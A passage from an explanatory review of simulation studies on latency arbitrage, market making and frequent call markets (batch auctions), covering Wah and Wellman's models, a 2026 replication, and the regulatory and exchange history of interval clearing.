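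The released code also appears to have a bug in how it routes orders. The routing function decides whether an order is a buy or a sell by checking whether its quantity is positive. Every quantity is positive, so the function treats every order as a buy and can send sellers to the wrong exchange. This bug probably didn't produce the published results. When Ratliff-Crain and colleagues added it to their model, its results matched the published ones less closely in most settings. The complete released code also matched poorly, with single-exchange surpluses 11 to 18% above the published ones.

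Fragmentation looks much better under the replicators' rule. Orders fill faster on two exchanges than on one in every setting, and faster still with an arbitrageur in nearly all of them. When there is a delay, total surplus is higher on two exchanges than on one, with or without the arbitrageur. The only exception is environment 1 at delay 700 with the arbitrageur. (The replicators' text gives the delay as 900, but their table shows the exception at 700.) Adding the arbitrageur to two exchanges still lowers total surplus in 11 of 13 cases, and it still widens spreads.

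Ratliff-Crain and colleagues defend their rule on the grounds that traders should use all the information they have, and that η = 1 should switch the threshold off, as Wah and Wellman say it does. In the released code, even a trader with η = 1 can end up bidding its full valuation on the wrong exchange. These are good arguments about what a sensible trader would do. But Ratliff-Crain and colleagues are wrong to say that Wah and Wellman's paper gives no detail about the rule beyond its two-sentence definition. Wah and Wellman mention, when discussing their results, that traders decide by the best quote on their home exchange, "not the NBBO".

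That settles which quote the original traders used, but not what price they put on their orders. The replicators changed both at once, so their comparison can't show which matters more. An obvious next test would be a trader who looks only at the quote in its home market but bids no more than that quote. The replicators thank Wellman for helpful discussions, but they don't report his view of the disagreement.

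Another problem is that Ratliff-Crain and colleagues reused the original equilibrium strategies instead of searching for new ones under their own rule. Their investors therefore play strategies suited to a different market, which can change the results a great deal. Two exchanges work essentially as one when there is no delay and traders see both exchanges' quotes. Yet in environment 1 the replicators get a surplus of 11,647 for two exchanges with no delay and 10,425 for a single exchange, because the two settings inherited different strategies. That difference of 1,222 is larger than the difference of 662 between investors' surplus at delay 100 with the arbitrageur (11,087) and on a single exchange (10,425).

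In environment 1 without the arbitrageur, all investors use the same strategy at delay 0 and at delay 900, so comparing these two settings avoids the problem. The longer delay raises surplus by about 5% in the original, from 11,807 to 12,358, and by 23% under the replicators' rule, from 11,647 to 14,370. The surprising claim that separation can help a continuous market therefore holds under both rules, at least for these simple traders.

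### When professional traders help

Like a latency arbitrageur, a market maker profits from other people's orders, but it does so by earning the spread between its standing offers to buy and to sell. *Welfare Effects of Market Making in Continuous Double Auctions* (Wah and Wellman, 2015) adds a market maker to a single continuous exchange, with investors much like those in the two-market model. The market maker forecasts the share's final value and places a ladder of buy orders below that forecast and a ladder of sell orders above it.

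The earlier example shows how a market maker can help. Suppose the two sellers, at 8 and 11, and the two buyers, at 9 and 15, now arrive in random order. Of the 24 possible orders of arrival, 8 produce the full gain of 7 and the other 16 produce 5, for an average of about 5.67. If a market maker always offers to buy at 9.50 and sell at 10.50, the seller at 8 and the buyer at 15 both trade with it, and the other two stay out because they would lose money at its prices. The total gain is then 7 every time. The market maker keeps 1 and the investors get 6, slightly more than their average without it. If its spread were wider than about 1.33, the investors would be worse off than without it.

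In the simulations, the market maker made a profit in every environment and raised total surplus in all but two of the equilibrium comparisons. Whether investors gained depended mostly on how much time they had. They typically gained when trading was thin and time was short. With plenty of time, they were often worse off, because the market maker's profit exceeded the surplus it added. Investors with plenty of time can return to the market and undo a bad trade, so they have less need to pay a market maker to trade immediately.

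In an expanded version of the study under the same title, Wah, Wright and Wellman (2017) found that adding market makers increased investors' gains, because competition between the market makers narrowed their spreads.

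## Clearing trades at intervals instead of continuously

Market makers can prevent some bad trades in a continuous market, but the exchange still matches every order as soon as it can. Wah and Wellman favor replacing this rule with a frequent call market, also called a frequent batch auction, which matches orders at intervals. Their simulated investors usually earned more in a call market than in a continuous one, but the group later found conditions in which this advantage disappears.

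### How a call market clears

Suppose an exchange clears once a second. Each second has four steps:

1. Traders submit, change and cancel limit orders, and nobody can see anyone else's.
2. At the end of the second, the exchange ranks the buy orders from the highest price down and the sell orders from the lowest price up. It pairs them off for as long as the buyer will pay at least what the seller wants.
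3. All the paired orders trade at one price, at which buyers want exactly as many shares as sellers offer. If a range of prices would do, the exchange can take the midpoint.
4. Unfilled orders carry over to the next second, and the exchange publishes the best of them as the new bid and ask.

Say the buy orders are at $10.06, $10.05 and $10.00, and the sell orders are at $9.97, $9.99 and $10.04. Only the first two pairs can trade. Any price between $10.00 and $10.04 balances supply and demand, and both trades take place at the midpoint, $10.02. The other two orders remain, so the new quote is $10.00 bid, $10.04 ask.

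In a call market, the order of arrival within the second makes no difference. In the earlier example with sellers at 8 and 11 and buyers at 9 and 15, the only trade is between the seller at 8 and the buyer at 15, which yields the largest possible gain.

A tiny lead in speed also loses most of its value. In a continuous market, a firm that learns some news one millisecond before its rivals can trade against out-of-date orders before their owners cancel them. In a market that clears every second, the lead matters only if the news breaks in the last millisecond before clearing. Even then, as Wah and colleagues pointed out in their 2013 letter to the futures regulator, the firm can't see the waiting orders and has to compete on price with other fast firms. If several of them want to buy, they push up the clearing price, which benefits the slow seller.

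### Two arguments for the same design

Four years after Wellman's 2009 proposal, the economists Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, arrived at the same design from exchange data. They found that the prices of nearly identical assets in different markets move together almost perfectly over periods a person would notice, but not over milliseconds. One price moves first, and the fastest trader can profit from out-of-date quotes for the other asset. In their theoretical model, traders who post quotes widen their spreads to cover these losses, so ordinary investors pay for the race for speed.

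This argument does not depend on a fragmented market or a slow public feed. The Michigan group adds that continuous matching wastes gains from trade even when nobody has a speed advantage. Budish and colleagues suggested an auction every second in their 2013 draft and every tenth of a second in the version published in 2015.

### What investors gain in the simulations

In *Latency arbitrage in fragmented markets*, Wah and Wellman set the call market's clearing interval equal to the delay of the public quote in the two-exchange markets. The table gives total surplus, including the arbitrageur's profit, in the best equilibrium they found for each market.

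| Environment and interval | Two exchanges, with arbitrageur | Two exchanges, no arbitrageur | One continuous exchange | Call market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 100 steps | 9,406 | 10,373 | 10,383 | 13,471 |
| 2, 50 steps | 135,594 | 135,789 | 136,140 | 141,816 |
| 2, 100 steps | 126,900 | 136,542 | 136,140 | 136,961 |
| 3, 75 steps | 27,858 | 29,271 | 27,482 | 30,587 |
| 3, 100 steps | 26,833 | 29,277 | 27,482 | 27,665 |

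In the first row, removing the arbitrageur adds 967 to the total, and switching to a call market adds another 3,098, so about three-quarters of the improvement comes from batching orders. Merging the two exchanges contributes almost nothing, since one continuous exchange does no better than two exchanges without an arbitrageur. Background traders gain more from the arbitrageur's removal (4,454) than from batching (3,098), because they also recover the arbitrageur's profit.

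In environment 1, the call market's worst equilibrium at any interval yields more surplus (12,403) than the best equilibrium in any continuous market (12,358). Investors also demand much smaller margins in the call market, averaging 682 at an interval of 100 steps compared with 1,377 on the single continuous exchange, and they usually trade more often. In the other two environments, they generally trade less often in the call market than in the continuous markets, but each trade produces more surplus.

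Surplus can fall if the interval is too long. In environment 3, it falls from 30,587 to 27,665 when the interval grows from 75 steps to 100. Investors would then do better on two continuous exchanges, provided nobody exploited the delay between them. The margins traders demand may also contribute to the drop. At 100 steps, 18% of traders demand margins of 1,000 to 2,000, a strategy that none of them use at the shorter intervals. On the single continuous exchange in the same environment, 25% use it, and surplus is about equally low.

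Trades also take longer. In environments 2 and 3, the average time from order to trade rises steadily as the interval lengthens. In environment 1 it levels off at about 20 steps, but this understates the real wait, because the clock restarts whenever a returning trader replaces an order. Wah and Wellman think most investors would hardly notice a one-second delay. In the 2013 model, where delay carried a heavy penalty, clearing once a second still raised total surplus.

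The 2026 replication did not include call markets, so it does not check these figures. The uncertainty about the greedy threshold could also matter here, even with a single exchange, because in a call market a bid at the trader's full valuation is more likely to trade.

### Would traders choose it?

The benefits of a call market depend on traders choosing to use it. *Strategic Market Choice* (Wah, Hurd and Wellman, 2015) models this choice as a game between 21 fast and 21 slow traders. Each trader picks a bidding strategy and either a continuous market or a call market that clears every 100 steps, and stays in that market for the full 12,000 steps. The researchers also placed some extra traders permanently in each market. Without them, a trader who left a market that everyone had joined would have nobody to trade with, so everyone choosing the same market would automatically be an equilibrium.

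"Fast" here refers to how often traders return to the market. Fast traders return every 250 steps on average and slow traders every 500, so slow traders' orders tend to reflect older news. Both gaps are longer than the clearing interval. The game therefore shows how call markets perform when some traders have fresher information, which is a bigger advantage than a lead of a few microseconds.

The four environments differ in mean reversion (strongest in environment I) and in the number of extra traders (highest in IV). If there are several equilibria of the same kind, the table shows the one with the highest total.

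| Environment | Market everyone chooses | Fast traders' surplus | Slow traders' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Call | 14,469 | 12,819 | 27,288 |
| I | Continuous | 14,598 | 12,662 | 27,261 |
| II | Call | 14,697 | 6,353 | 21,050 |
| II | Continuous | 15,355 | 5,887 | 21,242 |
| III | Call | 13,909 | 6,532 | 20,441 |
| III | Continuous | 14,483 | 5,251 | 19,734 |
| IV | Call | 12,856 | 5,211 | 18,067 |

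In every environment, it is an equilibrium for all traders to choose the call market. In the first three, it is also an equilibrium for all of them to choose the continuous market. The researchers found no equilibrium in which fast and slow traders choose different markets. In environment II, the call market is better for slow traders but slightly worse overall, because fast traders lose more than slow traders gain.

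Wah and colleagues compare fast and slow traders to predators and prey. They held all other traders' choices of market fixed and worked out which market would be best for the one remaining trader. Fast traders nearly always do best in the market where the slow traders are. Slow traders prefer to be with other slow traders and away from fast ones. In environment III, when the other slow traders are split evenly and all the fast traders are in the continuous market, a slow trader does best in the call market in 90% of the cases examined. This falls to 37% when all the fast traders move to the call market. In environment IV, where the call market always has plenty of orders, slow traders mostly prefer the call market regardless of which market the fast traders choose.

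Wah and colleagues conclude that a real call market could attract enough trade to survive, but judging by their figures, starting one would be hard. When everyone else is in the continuous market, which is roughly the situation today, a slow trader gains by moving to the call market in at most 17% of cases, and a fast trader never gains. A new call market would need a large group of investors to move together, or some other guaranteed source of orders.

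Li and Das (2016) are more optimistic that a call market can attract trade in *An Agent-Based Model of Competition Between Financial Exchanges*. Their traders can switch markets each time they return to trade. Twenty informed traders receive noisy estimates of the share's true value, and 20 background traders want to trade immediately at whatever price they can get. When the informed traders choose the market whose price is furthest from their estimate, most orders go to the call market. When they learn from experience which market is more profitable, they send over 90% of their orders to the call market.

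The rules for background traders probably contribute to this result. A buyer compares the continuous market's lowest ask with the call market's last price. Only the ask includes half the spread, so the call market will often look cheaper.

Li and Das measure welfare by how much background traders lose to informed ones. These losses are smaller in a call market than in an ordinary continuous market, and much smaller still in a continuous market with a market maker that aims only to break even. Li and Das set this last option aside because exchanges have been moving away from appointing official market makers. They didn't test whether a call market could draw trade away from a continuous market with a market maker.

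### How long should the interval be?

In *Empirical Mechanism Design for Optimizing Clearing Interval in Frequent Call Markets*, Brinkman and Wellman (2017) looked for a better-founded clearing interval than the convenient round number of one second. Brinkman's (2018) doctoral thesis under Wellman, *Understanding Financial Market Behavior through Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, describes the work in detail. He simulated markets with 25, 58 or 238 traders over 5,000 or 10,000 steps. For each of a range of intervals, he searched for equilibria among 14 strategies and compared the surplus with the most that the traders could have earned.

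He also varied adverse selection. In the low setting, the share's value returns quickly to its mean, and in the high setting, each piece of news has a lasting effect.

With low adverse selection, surplus rises as the interval gets longer, then drops sharply once traders have too few chances to trade. In most of these markets, the best interval cuts the surplus lost under continuous trading roughly in half. With 238 traders and the longer run, efficiency rises from about 84% of the maximum under continuous trading to 95% at the best interval. In busy markets, a wide range of intervals works well, so the exact choice matters less than having a call market at all.

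When adverse selection is high, very short intervals do about as well as a continuous market and longer ones do worse, even with 238 traders. This is a problem for supporters of call markets who want to protect investors from better-informed traders. It is also consistent with environment II of the 2015 game, where total surplus was slightly lower in the call market. But these models give some traders a long-lasting information advantage, so they don't show that call markets fail against traders who are only a millisecond faster.

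The simulations can't give the best interval in seconds, because their steps have no fixed length. In *Too Fast or Too Slow?*, a working paper published by the SEC, Fricke and Gerig (2015) estimate that the best interval for a typical US stock is 0.2 to 0.9 seconds. Their estimate depends on how volatile the stock is, how heavily it trades and how closely its value follows that of other securities. Brinkman reports that a later version of their paper gives one to three seconds for S&P 500 shares. By his account, Budish and colleagues' calculations imply that the shortest interval that would stop the speed race is between a millisecond and a second.

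### Objections and replies

In a call market, the exchange need not give earlier orders priority within an interval, so it can easily prevent a race to place the first order in each auction. Some critics, including a commentator cited by Wah and colleagues, expect such a race to replace the one in continuous markets.

A rush to be last is harder to rule out. The trading firm Optiver argued in 2014 that traders would wait for news just before the clear and then trade against out-of-date orders. The Michigan researchers reply that such news would rarely arrive at the right moment, and that sealed orders and price competition would limit the profit. But their models don't let traders choose when to arrive, so they have never tested this reply in simulation. Mastrolia and Xu (2024), in *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design*, found that a strategic trader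 can gain by arriving at the last moment and using information accumulated during the auction. Sealing the orders should hide much of that information, but not news from outside the auction.

Several researchers have proposed clearing at random times to stop last-moment orders. Wah and colleagues reply that this leaves the expected value of speed unchanged. Suppose a firm has a one-millisecond lead and the market clears every second. If the clearing times are fixed, the firm can exploit only news that arrives in the final millisecond. If they are random, it can exploit news that arrives at any time, but only if the market happens to clear within the next millisecond. The chance is about one in a thousand either way. Outsiders would also find it hard to check that the exchange was really choosing the times at random.

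This answer works for news that breaks unexpectedly. It doesn't address a trader who deliberately waits to see what happens, which is safe when the clearing time is fixed but risky when it is random. Liu, Polukarov and colleagues found in *Call Markets with Adaptive Clearing Intervals* (2021) that random and fixed intervals perform almost identically when markets clear equally often. Their simulated traders act in random order, so the comparison doesn't test deliberate waiting either.

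Other sceptics say that several call markets would have to clear at the same moment. Wah and colleagues consider this unnecessary, since traders can't see the orders waiting in any of them. But that seems hasty, because if one exchange clears half a second before another, everyone can use the first exchange's price when bidding on the second, and orders already waiting there may be out of date. None of the group's simulations has more than one call market, so they can't settle the point.

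The practical objections to clearing at intervals are weaker, because many exchanges already open and close the day with a call auction. Software can also sort orders as they arrive, so the price is ready when the interval ends.

### The 2013 letter and what followed

In their 2013 letter, Wah and colleagues asked the futures regulator to confirm that call markets could seal orders for a short interval without breaking disclosure rules, and that brokers could send orders to such markets under any best-execution rules. They also wanted exchanges to be accountable for keeping the orders secret and giving no favoured customers early access. They did not ask the regulator to make call markets compulsory, because they did not know enough about the costs and benefits.

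The idea soon had some official support. New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, endorsed frequent batch auctions in March 2014. That June, the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, said she was open to competitive solutions that might include such auctions.

Exchanges have mostly adopted partial versions of interval clearing. By 2015, the currency platform EBS was batching orders over random intervals of one to three milliseconds. The Chicago Stock Exchange later added an auction that interrupts continuous trading for about half a second. Since 2015, Cboe has run auctions of up to a tenth of a second in Europe, alongside its continuous market.

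Taiwan's exchanges moved from clearing at intervals to continuous trading. The futures exchange shortened its clearing interval from 30 seconds to 20 and then 10, before switching mainly to continuous trading in 2002. The stock exchange, which had long cleared at intervals, made the same change in March 2020. Those intervals were much longer than the ones Wellman and Budish have in mind, but the exchanges evidently saw more demand for immediate trading than for batching.

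The SEC has proposed rescinding the trade-through rule, which protects quotes that other exchanges display continuously. Rescinding it could make it easier to start a call market for shares in the US, though brokers would still have to determine that waiting for the next auction was in their customers' interest.
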